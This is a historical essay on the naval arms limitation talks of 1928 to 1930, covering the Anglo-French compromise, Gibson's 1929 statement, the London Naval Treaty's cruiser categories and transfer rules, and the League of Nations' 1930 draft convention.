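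Cushendun, who had replaced Cecil as the minister for disarmament, denied any such arrangement. One ground for suspicion was Briand's note of 20 July, which said that if the plan failed, the two governments would be under an "urgent obligation" to agree on a common policy. Cushendun later explained that the British had not answered this passage because it seemed to suggest a formal alliance. He also considered the British concession on the reserves smaller than his critics did. *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State* reported that he told American diplomats in August that Britain could probably never have sustained its objection anyway.

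### How the terms came out

Chamberlain announced the agreement in the Commons on 30 July but would not give its terms until the other naval powers had received them. The telegrams sent to Washington, Rome and Tokyo that day described the four classes but left out the reserves. Hall thinks Chamberlain was trying to hide that part from the Americans, but by 5 August Chamberlain had told the American chargé d'affaires in London about it. The Italian government learned of it officially only at the end of September.

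French newspapers meanwhile praised the agreement as the start of something larger, and rumours spread of a secret alliance and a pooling of the two fleets. In late September William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* printed a confidential circular from the French foreign ministry to its diplomats. The circular said that the British cared only about limiting large cruisers, and that freedom to build small ones "doubtless" left "a door open for a naval armaments race". The Spectator (1928) called the disclosure most unhappy, because the French comments printed with the terms gave them an anti-American twist. On 5 October the *Echo de Paris* printed a summary of all three notes. *Navy Agreement*, a cable in the Papers Past archive of New Zealand newspapers, relayed the summary along with the bargain over reserves. The two governments published the documents only after this. The British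 Cabinet (1928) had considered holding them back until after the American presidential election in November.

Cushendun told the Lords that earlier publication would not have stopped the rumours, since anyone could have claimed that a secret agreement lay behind the published one. He may have been right about the rumours of an alliance, but the secrecy also made the terms look worse than the working proposal for a committee that he said they were.

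### The American reply

The American government rejected the plan on 28 September. It had drafted its answer before receiving the full notes. When they arrived, Kellogg, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France (Armour)*, struck out the draft's final paragraph and a few phrases about not having seen the whole text, and left the rest unchanged. The Americans were therefore objecting to the four classes themselves, regardless of their views on the reserves bargain or the secrecy.

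The Americans' main complaint was that the plan limited the larger cruisers they wanted but not the smaller ones Britain wanted. They had rejected almost the same division in 1927, when the British had at least offered a figure for small cruisers, though the Americans thought it so high that it was hardly a limit. The new plan gave no figure for small cruisers, and the Americans called it "even more objectionable". They also refused to exempt submarines of 600 tons or less.

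Time repeated the 1927 argument that the United States, with few naval bases, needed large ships for their range. This does not quite fit the plan, which divided cruisers by their guns. The United States could have built any number of 10,000-ton cruisers, with all the range that size allowed, as long as they carried 6-inch guns. A stronger American objection, quoted in a cable in Papers Past, was that limits on 8-inch cruisers alone "would only add enormously to the comparative offensive power" of a nation with many merchant ships, which could mount 6-inch guns in wartime. Deleuze had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that it was pointless to limit 6-inch warships when merchant ships could carry the same guns. The Americans answered that this was why they needed bigger guns, and that Britain, with the most liners, would gain most from his rule.

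In the same reply, the United States offered to consider the special needs of France, Italy or any other naval power. It suggested that each could vary the share of its total tonnage given to each class by a percentage to be agreed, with any increase in one class taken from the others. In the notation used earlier, this meant ceilings of (1 + m) × C(i) within a total of T, with m left to negotiation. Japan had proposed a transfer of this kind in June 1927 and Britain in March 1928, so all three supporters of category limits had now suggested some exception to them.

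### Italy and Japan answer

The Italian government replied in early October that it would not discuss navies separately from armies and air forces. It would accept any limit on its own forces, however low, provided no other continental European power had more. For navies, it still preferred a single total to limits by category. It also suggested postponing the replacement of old battleships, which would have saved money but had little to do with the compromise.

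The plan set the same maximum for every country, which seemed to give Italy the equality with France that it had always wanted. But the maximum didn't cover small submarines and light cruisers, so France could have outbuilt Italy in those types. The Italians also objected that each country would have to present and carry out "as large a naval programme as possible".

They had a point, because a common maximum must be high enough for the country that wants the most. If the United States had insisted on the 25 large cruisers Admiral Jones asked for in 1927, the maximum would have been at least 250,000 tons. The five powers together could then have claimed 125 such ships, compared with the roughly 25 they had built or under construction in June 1927. Each power would have named its own figure, and some would have chosen a low one to save money. But a government that expected later treaties to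 start from these figures had a reason to name a high one and then build up to it.

Japan accepted the plan in principle. Toynbee thinks the Japanese were largely indifferent. The plan would also have benefited them, since they had been asking for 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller ships and it let them claim 100 per cent in large cruisers and large submarines.

The American and Italian refusals ended the compromise. In November the Commons debated a censure motion in which the former prime minister David Lloyd George regretted that Britain had abandoned limits on small submarines and cruisers (Hansard prints the text). Bridgeman told the House that the compromise was dead, and that Britain was under no obligation over the reserves either.

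In February 1929 the American Senate voted by 68 to 12 for fifteen new cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Hall largely blames the British government for the vote. The Anglo-French compromise probably won votes for the bill, but the House had passed the bill in March 1928, before the compromise existed, so the failure at Geneva had already created much of the support for it.

### Who decides which ships count

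The compromise exposed a weakness of category limits that the debates of 1926 and 1927 had mostly passed over. Moving the line between two categories can favour one navy as much as changing the limits themselves. In July 1927, for example, Britain wanted 12 cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and 58 of 6,000 tons with 6-inch guns. The American plan under discussion allowed 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons and 20 of 7,500, all with 8-inch guns.

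| Cruisers that count towards the limit | British fleet of 70, tons | American fleet of 45, tons |
|---|---|---|
| All cruisers | 468,000 | 400,000 |
| Only those with guns above 6 inches | 120,000 | 400,000 |
| Only those with guns above 8 inches | 0 | 0 |

The ships are the same in every row. Britain has the larger fleet if all cruisers count, but the American fleet is more than three times as large as the British one if only cruisers with guns above 6 inches count. Limiting each country to 150,000 tons of these cruisers would have required no change in the British plan and would have forced the Americans to give up most of their cruisers. The British could still have called the rule equal, because its wording was the same for both countries.

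Leaving ships below a threshold unlimited also changes what navies build. Navies had built cruisers up to the Washington ceiling after 1922, and the compromise would likewise have given them a reason to build submarines of exactly 600 tons and large cruisers with 6-inch guns, since neither would have counted toward the limits. The limits would then have covered a shrinking part of each navy.

Even a treaty with a single total needs a rule for which vessels, such as harbour launches, are too small or too weak to count. The Admiralty's March plan had a sensible exemption of this kind. The compromise, however, exempted ships that mattered in war, and Britain and France each exempted the type they most wanted to build.

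The American demand for a limit on every type of warship would have closed the largest gap, but it would not have settled where to divide large cruisers from small ones, the question that had defeated the Geneva conference. Transfer makes the placement of that line less important. A badly placed line harms a navy less if it can move 10 per cent of its tonnage across the line than if it can move none, and if it can move everything, the line no longer matters. So a country that loses the argument over boundaries has good reason to ask for transfer, even if it supports category limits in general.

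### Gibson's statement of 22 April 1929

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and wanted to repair relations with Britain. The Preparatory Commission began its sixth session on 15 April, and a week later Gibson read a statement whose wording he and Hoover had agreed on. *The President's News Conference* (Hoover, 1929) includes the full text.

Gibson said that each delegate's duty had been to defend his government's view during the first reading, but was now to find concessions. He added that the United States would defer on armies to the countries primarily concerned. France could therefore hope for American support on the question of its trained reserves without making a naval concession in return.

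On navies, he said that his government still considered tonnage limits by category the "simplest, fairest, and most practical method". Since other delegations could not accept this method unmodified, his government had looked for a compromise among those already before the Commission. It was "disposed to accept the French proposal as a basis of discussion". Under that proposal, made in 1927, each navy would have a total tonnage and divide it among categories.

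But Gibson was describing a modified version of the plan Paul-Boncour had tabled. The French text had let a state transfer as much tonnage as it thought indispensable after a year's notice. Gibson recalled that delegates had since suggested two restrictions in informal talks. A state could increase a category only by an agreed percentage, and it could not take the tonnage from categories fixed by an existing treaty. These restrictions met the main British objections of 1927. The percentage limit would keep France from turning most of its fleet into submarines, and the exclusion would protect the Washington limits on capital ships and carriers. With a 10 per cent limit, the invented navy could have at most 55 submarines, compared with 300 under the original French plan.

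The United States accepted only the method, and Gibson said that each navy's tonnage and the percentage it could transfer were matters for a final conference. He also offered to consider a formula comparing ships by age, size and gun calibre as well as tonnage, but did not produce one.

His one firm condition, repeated from the reply of September 1928, was that no type of warship be left unrestricted. If that was met, the United States would agree to any reduction, "however drastic". He added that a country's naval needs depended mainly on the size of other navies. This contradicted the British view that cruiser needs were absolute, a view that had caused much of the trouble in 1927.

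The next day Hoover told reporters, on condition that they did not quote him, that the aim was to find a new basis for discussion, not to compromise. He had conceded nothing on parity with Britain, but he had given way on transfer, and Gibson himself had used the word "compromise". According to a cable in the Evening Post, officials in Washington said that the United States had approved the French flexible categories for the first time, although it had suggested much the same thing in September. Fred Britten, chairman of the House naval committee, called the speech a complete surrender of the American position at Geneva in 1927, according to the Gisborne Times' *Arms Limitation* (1929).

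Britten exaggerated, because accepting a method without figures committed the United States to very little. The Americans may even have hoped to benefit, since a right to transfer tonnage might have let them exchange surplus destroyers for cruisers, as the Japanese had proposed in 1927. Gibson did not mention this. He said that other countries would not accept strict categories, and that is probably enough to explain the American decision.

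### The replies and the postponement

The British welcomed the statement at once. Chamberlain told the Commons on 24 April that Britain and the United States agreed on the main principles and differed only about how to divide ships into categories, and he attached great importance to the "greater elasticity" of the new suggestions. Joseph Kenworthy, an opposition member, complained that this contained nothing definite. When another member asked about small submarines, Chamberlain replied that Britain had always wanted to limit every class and had made an exception in 1928 only to secure progress (Hansard, 1929). The Otago Daily Times' *Naval Disarmament* (1929) reported that Baldwin endorsed reductions in every class of warship in a broadcast the next day.

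The French delegate, René Massigli, was friendly but less specific. Papers Past's *Geneva Conference* records that after Gibson spoke about army reserves on 26 April and urged everyone to make concessions, Massigli said France was ready to put her cards on the table, and Sato said Japan would make all the concessions it could. On 6 May Massigli withdrew the French demand for international supervision, which the Americans and British had opposed since 1926. France thus gave up one of its main conditions for disarmament soon after the Americans had moved towards its long-held views on reserves and transfer, though nobody announced a bargain.

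On the same day the Commission reached the naval clauses and put them off. Sato asked to wait until the interested governments had studied the American suggestions, and Cushendun supported him. According to Papers Past's *For Disarmament*, Cushendun said that Gibson had offered a method but no definite proposals, and that nobody could examine it in "an hour, a day, or a week". *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* reports that Massigli and De Marinis made only short speeches before Gibson accepted the delay and the debate closed.

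The delegates had little to examine because Gibson had not shown them the formula for comparing ships, though he told a British official privately that it was ready in the president's safe. Without it, governments could not know whether the treaty would count a cruiser's actual tons or an adjusted figure, so they could not judge what a 10 per cent transfer would let them build. According to Papers Past's *Naval Disarmament*, the British Cabinet also wanted to wait until after the general election to hold a naval conference, though it favoured preliminary studies.

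Cushendun hoped that the naval powers would agree among themselves before the Commission's next session, and the Commission left its chairman to call that session when they seemed ready. The Conservatives lost the election on 30 May, and a Labour government under Ramsay MacDonald, whose party had promised better relations with the United States, took over the negotiations.

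## 1930: the London treaty adopts categories with limited transfer

MacDonald and Hoover settled most of the Anglo-American cruiser dispute before the other powers joined the talks. During 1929 the Labour government reduced Britain's demand from 70 cruisers to 50, and Britain and the United States agreed in principle on parity in every type of ship by the end of 1936. In October, while MacDonald was visiting Washington, Britain invited the other signatories of the Washington naval treaty to a conference in London.

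In a memorandum that December, summarised in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Naval Armaments* (1929), the French government still preferred to limit total tonnage but would accept a compromise on how navies divided it among types of ship. Its other requests proved harder to meet. France asked whether the Mediterranean powers could guarantee one another against aggression, and repeated that its naval needs depended on the general level of armaments. The French Senate was also considering a calculation of each country's theoretical naval needs, based on its territory, coasts and sea routes. This gave the British Empire 10, the United States 4.2, France 3, Japan 1.6 and Italy 1. On this basis France could have claimed three times Italy's tonnage, while Italy still demanded equal tonnage.

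### The debate of 30 January

The conference opened on 21 January 1930. Three governments had items on the agenda for the full session on 30 January. Britain proposed limits by category. France proposed global tonnage, along with a compromise it called "transactional", after the French word for a settlement in which both sides give way. Italy wanted the conference to fix the ratios between the navies and each navy's total tonnage.

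Under the French scheme described in Papers Past's *Compromise Plan*, each state would name a total tonnage that it promised not to exceed and declare how it would divide that total among categories. It could then move an agreed percentage, perhaps 10 per cent, from one category to another, provided it gave notice and reduced one category by as much as it increased the other. This was Paul-Boncour's plan of 1927 with the cap on transfers that Gibson had described in 1929. France wanted to allow transfers among all categories, including battleships and submarines, but the newspaper thought the other powers were unlikely to agree. The suggested list of categories also put light cruisers and destroyers in a single class, so a navy could have exchanged one for the other without using its transfer allowance.

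Gibson repeated the American argument that categories would let each navy know exactly what the others were planning, but he accepted that a single total might have advantages for countries with smaller building programmes. André Tardieu, the French prime minister, similarly said that categories were more satisfactory for the naval powers and that global tonnage was better for countries whose navies were less important.

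Dino Grandi, now the Italian foreign minister, objected to the order of business. He called the choice between totals and categories a question of method and the ratios a question of principle. He said Italy would join the discussion of method but would not commit itself on any point until the powers had settled the ratios and the totals. Henry Stimson, who had succeeded Kellogg as secretary of state, proposed sending the questions of method to a committee of all five delegations, and the conference agreed.

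### How much transfer, and between which ships

The committee soon found that a percentage rule gives more freedom to a large navy than to a small one. Papers Past's *Limitation of Navies* connected this point with Italy's reservations and gave the example of a navy with three cruisers of 10,000 tons each. A 10 per cent transfer would let that navy move 3,000 tons, but it would have to scrap a whole cruiser to do so and could replace only 3,000 of the 10,000 tons in another category. A navy with eighteen such cruisers could move 18,000 tons, so it could scrap one and use all 10,000 tons elsewhere.

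This supports Tardieu's remark. According to Papers Past, the French were considering a remedy that would allow a transfer of 20 per cent for France and Italy and 10 per cent for the other three powers. For the navy with three large cruisers, 20 per cent would still be less than one ship, though it would have helped with destroyers and submarines. The larger powers objected that France and Italy could use the wider margin to build more large cruisers and upset the balance among the other three.

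On 4 February Albert Alexander, the British navy minister, presented a different compromise. The table compares it with the French plan and the rules in April's London treaty.

| Type of ship | French plan, January | British plan, February | Treaty, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships and aircraft carriers | About 10 per cent | No transfer | No transfer |
| Heavy cruisers | About 10 per cent | Limited transfer to smaller ships only | No general transfer, but a special exchange for the United States |
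| Light cruisers and destroyers | One class, so free exchange between them | Up to 100 per cent between them | 10 per cent between them |
| Submarines | About 10 per cent | No transfer mentioned | No transfer |

The British plan would have set one total for light cruisers and destroyers, which a navy could use entirely for either. Britain had again offered flexibility in the ships it feared least. It objected to including submarines on the grounds that submarine and cruiser tonnage were obviously not interchangeable, which was true, but also true of destroyer and cruiser tonnage. The Americans wanted to exclude 10,000-ton cruisers from transfers and were willing to let some carrier tonnage be used for small cruisers.

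The meeting of 4 February ended close to deadlock, although every delegation said it expected a solution. By 17 February, according to Papers Past's *Present Position*, the experts had a scheme that combined the two methods, and the powers only had to fill in the tonnages. The London experts took less than three weeks to resolve a question that had divided the Preparatory Commission for nearly four years. They were working from concessions both sides had already made, and they did not have to agree on the figures.

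### The limits for three navies

All five powers signed the London treaty on 22 April 1930, but only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted the tonnage limits in its Part III. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the text. The limits set how many tons of completed ships each navy could have on 31 December 1936.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the American figure |
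|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Sum, which the treaty does not give | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. A surface warship counted as a destroyer if it displaced no more than 1,850 tons and its guns were no larger than 5.1 inches. One that exceeded either figure counted as a cruiser, unless it was a capital ship or carrier. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt, as were slow and lightly armed ones of up to 2,000 tons. The treaty limited submarines of every size, whereas the Anglo-French compromise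 of 1928 would have exempted small ones.

Separate categories helped the Americans and Japanese agree. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of American tonnage in all auxiliary vessels, above all in heavy cruisers, where the Americans and British would not go beyond 60. Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, worked out a compromise that gave Japan the lower ratio in heavy cruisers and equality in submarines. Across the four categories, Japan's total came to just under 70 per cent of the American one. Under a single total at that ratio, Japan could have used the extra tonnage for heavy cruisers, which the Americans and British wanted to prevent.

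The Americans also agreed not to complete their sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, their seventeenth before 1937 or their eighteenth and last before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons would therefore equal 72 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage at the end of 1935 and 68 per cent a year later, when the treaty expired. The ratio would not fall to 60 per cent until 1938. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarises testimony that the navy secretary, Charles Adams, gave to the Senate's naval committee. He described the delay as a compromise with Japan and said it would also let American designers learn from the earlier ships.

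### Ten per cent in either direction

The general rule on transfer is in Article 17. It permits a transfer between light cruisers and destroyers of up to "ten percent of the allowed total tonnage" of the category that receives it. Because the percentage applies to the receiving category, the amount can differ with the direction. For Britain the two limits were:

- 10 per cent of 192,200, or 19,220 tons, from destroyers to light cruisers;
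- 10 per cent of 150,000, or 15,000 tons, from light cruisers to destroyers.

| British tonnage | Without transfer | Most light cruisers | Most destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 211,420 | 177,200 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 130,780 | 165,000 |
| Both together | 342,200 | 342,200 | 342,200 |

Britain could give up twelve destroyers of 1,500 tons and build three more cruisers of 6,000 tons, with 1,220 tons of the allowance left over. Or it could give up two cruisers of 7,500 tons for ten destroyers. The United States had nearly equal limits in the two categories, so it could move 14,350 tons into light cruisers or 15,000 tons into destroyers. It had far more destroyers than it needed, but the rule let it exchange them for only one more 10,000-ton cruiser.

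The French plan would have allowed much more movement between these two types, because it put them in one class and let Britain divide the combined 342,200 tons as it liked. For other ships the difference was small. A 10 per cent transfer into every category would have let Britain raise its submarine limit from 52,700 to 57,970 tons, enough for five more boats of 1,000 tons. Its heavy-cruiser limit would have risen by 14,680 tons, enough for one more ship if the treaty had not also capped their number. A rival would still have had to plan for the extra submarines and cruiser, whereas Article 17 ruled out both.

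Article 17 also dropped the advance notice that France had offered since 1927. Under the treaty, a navy had up to a month after laying a new ship's keel to report the ship's details. The other navies lost little by this because so little tonnage could be transferred.

Britain had offered 100 per cent transfer between light cruisers and destroyers for the benefit of countries with special requirements, chiefly France and Italy. The treaty allowed only 10 per cent and gives no reason for the reduction. The most likely explanation is that the three largest navies had less use for transfers once France and Italy had declined to join them. The transfer rule that Tardieu had wanted for less important navies therefore applied only to those three.

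### The price of a heavy cruiser

Under Article 17, a navy gave up one ton of destroyers for each ton of light cruisers it added. Article 18 set a different rate for the United States, which could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers. One ton of heavy cruisers was thus worth a little over one and a half tons of light ones. The treaty's other figures suggest that 15,166 had a simpler origin than the formula Gibson had promised in 1929 for comparing ships by age, size and guns.

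| Fleet | Heavy cruisers | Heavy, tons | Light, tons | All cruisers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no exchange | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| United States, one exchange | 17 | 170,000 | 158,666 | 328,666 |
| United States, two exchanges | 16 | 160,000 | 173,832 | 333,832 |
| United States, three exchanges | 15 | 150,000 | 188,998 | 338,998 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |

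If the United States made all three exchanges, it would have as many heavy cruisers as Britain and almost the same total cruiser tonnage. To reach Britain's 339,000 tons, it needed 15,500 tons to close the original gap and 30,000 to replace the three heavy cruisers it gave up. Dividing those 45,500 tons by three gives 15,166.67 per ship, and the drafters dropped the fraction. The rate made the two cruiser fleets equal in size, but it did not measure how well the ships could fight.

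Stimson's first version of the idea supports this explanation. In a statement reported in TIME's *Conference Brutal Parallels*, he proposed in early February that Britain and the United States each have the option of duplicating the other's cruiser fleet. At that stage the Americans would have had 30,000 tons more of heavy cruisers than the British and 42,000 tons less of light ones. To copy the British fleet, they would have given up three heavy cruisers for 42,000 tons of light ones, or 14,000 tons for each heavy cruiser. By April the American allowance of light cruisers had fallen by 3,500 tons, and the rate had risen by a third of that amount, about 1,166 tons per heavy cruiser, with no change in the ship's design.

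The treaty kept only the American half of Stimson's offer, the option to replace heavy cruisers with light ones. MacDonald had said that tonnage might move from the 8-inch class to the 6-inch class but had not mentioned the reverse, so Britain received no right to replace light cruisers with three more heavy ones. MacDonald and Stimson both wanted parity, but their governments preferred different fleets. The option let the Americans claim equality without having to build a fleet like Britain's.

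American naval officers disagreed about whether this was parity. Admiral William Pratt, who was about to become the professional head of the navy, told the Senate committee that the right to 339,000 tons of cruisers was "absolute equality of tonnage". Admiral Charles Hughes, who then held the post, answered that the United States would have less tonnage than Britain if it built all eighteen heavy cruisers. Both were correct, because the treaty did not let the United States both match Britain's cruiser tonnage and build the fleet its own officers preferred.

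Six admirals, Hughes among them, told the committee that each country should be free to build the ships it wanted within its tonnage. One of them, Rear Admiral John Chase, said that identical ships do not serve two nations equally well. He would have given each country the same tonnage and let it choose its ships, subject to limits on each ship's size and guns. These officers of one of the world's two largest navies were making the French case for global tonnage, applied to cruisers. Tardieu's division between large and small navies was therefore too simple, because a large navy can also want a single total if its rival has more influence over where the categories begin and end.

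### An agreement on replacements

A month after the signing, the American government became concerned about the word "category" in Article 19. The article barred a navy from laying down more tonnage in a category than it needed to reach its limit or replace worn-out ships. The treaty used "category" for cruisers as a whole and "sub-category" for heavy and light ones, so a government could have argued that it was allowed to replace an old light cruiser with a heavy one.

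The table of limits seems to rule this out, but it applied to ships completed by the end of 1936. Article 19 also let navies lay down replacements for cruisers that would become too old between 1937 and 1939. On the looser reading, a navy could have started heavy cruisers in 1935 or 1936 to replace old light ones and finished them after the limits expired.

The American ambassador in Tokyo asked the Japanese government on 21 May to confirm that "category" meant "category or sub-category", so that a navy could replace a heavy cruiser only with a heavy one and a light cruiser only with a light one. Japan agreed three days later, and Britain agreed on 5 June with one reservation. Article 20 let Britain complete 91,000 tons of new cruisers by the end of 1936, and the British understood that some of these 6-inch ships would replace old cruisers with 7.5-inch guns, which the treaty counted as heavy.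 This exception moved tonnage from heavy cruisers to light ones, which worried nobody. The Senate approved the treaty on 21 July, on the understanding that no secret agreements modified it and that these notes were the only agreement about its interpretation.

### Why cruisers no longer prevented a treaty

In 1927 the British had wanted to limit both the size and the guns of most new cruisers, and the Americans had refused. The London treaty divided cruisers by their guns alone. The Americans accepted guns of no more than 6.1 inches on all but eighteen of their cruisers, and the British accepted that light cruisers, like heavy ones, could be as large as 10,000 tons. American light cruisers could then have the range the United States had always said it needed.

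Some American officers had also changed their minds about the 8-inch gun. Captain Van Keuren, a specialist in ship design, advised the delegation that two or more 6-inch cruisers could defeat an 8-inch one if they got close enough, because they manoeuvred better and fired faster. He thought designers had given up too much armour to fit 8-inch guns on 10,000-ton ships. Admiral Jones still opposed any reduction in heavy cruisers, but the delegation no longer depended on his advice, and he went home ill in late February.

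The United States agreed to eighteen heavy cruisers, five fewer than its programme of twenty-three, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Treaty*. Those five existed only as blueprints, according to another report in Papers Past. But the concession still went further than what the Americans had offered at Geneva, where they had refused any treaty that kept 8-inch guns off their other cruisers.

Agreement depended on Britain accepting fewer than the 70 cruisers it had wanted, as well as on dividing cruisers into two groups. Fifteen heavy cruisers at the treaty's 146,800 tons and 55 light ones of 6,000 tons each would have come to 476,800 tons, well above the 400,000 that the Americans had demanded in 1927. With 50 cruisers, Britain could have 35 light ones averaging about 5,500 tons and stay within 339,000. Without a cap on heavy cruisers, however, its rivals could have put 8-inch guns on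 every cruiser. If Britain had felt obliged to match them with ships of 10,000 tons, even 50 would have come to 500,000. The Labour government's decision to accept fewer ships did the most to reduce the total, and the cap on heavy cruisers made it safer for Britain to keep most of its cruisers small. The treaty's short term also helped, since the head of the Royal Navy would accept 50 cruisers only for a limited period.

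### France and Italy stay out of Part III

No comparable bargain was available in the Mediterranean. France planned to reach 725,000 tons by 1936, and Italy still wanted the same limit as France. Britain wanted a fleet equal to those of France and Italy together, so if France carried out a large programme and Italy matched it, Britain would have had to exceed the limits it had just agreed with the Americans.

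France would consider lower figures in return for a promise of help if it was attacked. MacDonald would not go beyond Britain's existing obligations to the League. Stimson looked for a milder assurance, such as a promise to consult, but Hoover believed that the Senate would reject the treaty if it came with any political guarantee. He told a British diplomat that Americans would rather spend $500 million matching a larger British fleet than guarantee France's security.

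MacDonald tried to separate France's needs from Italy's claims. In March he suggested that the French work out their figures as though Italy had no navy, or a small one. Tardieu agreed on condition that Britain and the United States press Italy to name its own figures, but French newspapers reported the plan, which angered the Italians and ended it. On 9 April the French asked for a lead of at least 240,000 tons over Italy. If Italy had 400,000 tons, France would have 640,000, which Britain still considered too high. The next day Grandi confirmed in a letter that Italy insisted on parity, and the heads of the delegations agreed to limit the tonnage of only three navies.

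This failure arose because no pair of figures for France and Italy could satisfy both governments, and totals and categories both required such figures. Grandi had been right in January that the ratios were the harder question, although his refusal to compromise helped to make them so. It is less clear whether France would have accepted the treaty's version of transfer. The French building plan provided for 96,000 tons of submarines, and France would have been unlikely to agree to the 52,700 tons allowed to each of the three larger navies, with no right to add more from other categories.

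France and Italy did sign the rest of the treaty. All five powers postponed most new battleships until after 1936 and limited new submarines to 2,000 tons, though each power could have three larger ones. They also agreed on rules for reporting and scrapping ships and for submarine attacks on merchant vessels. Article 24 left to later negotiations when and how the tonnage limits would apply between those two countries and the other three.

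Because the two countries could build as they liked, the British needed a way to respond. Article 21 allowed any of the three powers bound by the limits to raise its tonnage if it believed construction by an outside power had materially affected its national security. It had to name the category, the amount and the reasons, and the other two could then increase their tonnage in the same category proportionately. If Britain added 15,000 tons of destroyers because of French submarines, for example, the United States could also add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550.

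In his *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, Hoover (1930) called the result "the final abolition of competition in naval arms between the greatest naval powers". This was too optimistic, because the treaty ran for less than seven years and allowed a French building programme to raise the limits of all three navies.

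## 1930 to 1933: the League's draft convention combines both methods

The London treaty gave the Preparatory Commission the agreement among naval powers that it had been waiting for since May 1929. When the Commission resumed work in Geneva in November 1930, the delegations of the United States, Britain, Canada, the Irish Free State, Japan, France and Italy proposed a new text for almost all the naval articles. The other members accepted its main outline, and on 9 December the Commission finished a draft convention for armies, navies and air forces. In its report, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), the Commission wrote that the new text had overcome difficulties caused chiefly by "two conflicting systems of limitation".

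The draft set no tonnage figures for individual states. The Commission left those to the disarmament conference. Most of the numbers in the naval chapter, such as the 35,000-ton maximum for a capital ship, were illustrations copied from the Washington and London treaties. The Soviet delegation would have preferred a 10,000-ton maximum.

### A total, a declared division and a right to change it

Three articles of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) set out the system, and the Commission's report treats them as a single whole.

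- Article 11 caps each navy's global tonnage at the figure in Table I. It exempts the same small vessels as the London treaty, along with any special ships listed in an annex.
- Article 12 refers to Table II, which shows how each state intends to divide its total among categories while the convention lasts.
- Article 13 lets a state change that division on two conditions. No category may exceed the ceiling given for it in Table III. The state must also announce the amount transferred before it lays down the ships concerned, and Table III fixes how long in advance.

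The invented navy of 300,000 tons might enter 50,000 tons of submarines in Table II, with a ceiling of 55,000 tons and a one-year notice period in Table III. It could then own 55 submarines of 1,000 tons each if it gave up 5,000 tons of other ships and waited a year before starting the extra five.

This was the French plan of 1927 with a ceiling on transfers. In the notation used earlier, Table I gives T and Table II gives each C(i). Table III replaces the common margin, m, with a separate transfer ceiling for each country and ship type. The conference could set these ceilings to produce anything from plain category limits to a single total, so governments that disagreed about the method could all accept the articles.

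Article 13 also preserved stricter conditions that a state had accepted in another treaty. Britain, the United States and Japan therefore remained bound by the 10 per cent rule they had agreed in London, and none of the five Washington powers could use the article to build more battleships.

The categories in Table II followed the London treaty, with two adjustments for other navies. States outside Part III of that treaty could count light cruisers and destroyers as one category, so France and Italy could exchange one type for the other without using any transfer allowance. States with no capital ship above 8,000 tons had a separate subdivision for their small ships with big guns.

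### Three rules for an empty table

Table III contained no ceilings or notice periods, only three rules from which the conference was to work them out:

1. The figures must take account of each power's special circumstances and of the classes of ship involved.
2. Powers with a total of 100,000 tons or less have full freedom of transfer among surface ships.
3. For other powers, the amount of the transfer should vary "in inverse ratio" to their total tonnage.

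The Commission adopted the rules mainly to make the system work for small navies. It adopted the third rule in response to the London experts' point that a fixed percentage favours large navies.

But "amount" in the third rule could mean a percentage or a number of tons. Suppose three navies each keep one-eighth of their tonnage in submarines, and the conference lets a navy of 200,000 tons transfer 10 per cent of its total.

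| Navy's total, tons | Tons it could transfer if the percentage varies inversely | Tons it could transfer if the tonnage varies inversely |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | All 70,000 tons of surface ships | All 70,000 tons of surface ships |
| 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| 400,000 | 20,000 (5%) | 10,000 (2.5%) |

On the first reading, every navy above 100,000 tons could move the same 20,000 tons, enough to replace two 10,000-ton cruisers with thirteen destroyers of 1,500 tons. On the second, the largest navy could move the least. A navy of 400,000 tons could replace only one 10,000-ton cruiser, whereas a flat 10 per cent would have let that navy move 40,000 tons. On either reading, the conference would still have had to turn the allowance into a ceiling for each category.

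The rules also created a sharp break at 100,000 tons. A navy of that size, with one-eighth of its tonnage in submarines, could divide its other 87,500 tons among surface ship types as it liked. A navy of 101,000 tons could move only about 20,000 tons on the first reading and 40,000 on the second. A government just above the line would have gained more freedom by asking for a slightly smaller fleet. The Commission had labelled the 100,000 figure an illustration, so the conference could have moved the line or smoothed the break, but it never filled in the table.

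### What the governments reserved

Cecil, again representing Britain, accepted the three rules but said he regarded the first as governing the other two. The smaller naval powers saw at once that if special circumstances could override the second rule, other governments could argue against full freedom for a navy of 80,000 tons.

The Swedish delegate answered that his country could not accept any interpretation that weakened these guarantees. He said that small navies had obtained them in return for accepting many rules taken from the Washington and London treaties. Yugoslavia, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Poland agreed with him, and Norway announced that it would claim the greatest possible freedom of transfer. The Finnish delegate wanted all three rules to have equal standing. The Dutch delegate objected that Cecil's reading changed the scope of the system, and made a formal reservation.

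The Swedes had the better argument. Cecil's reading left Britain a way to contest later the right it had given the small navies, but the only support for that reading in the text was the order of the rules. On the Swedish reading, the first rule would still have been useful for setting the ceilings of larger navies.

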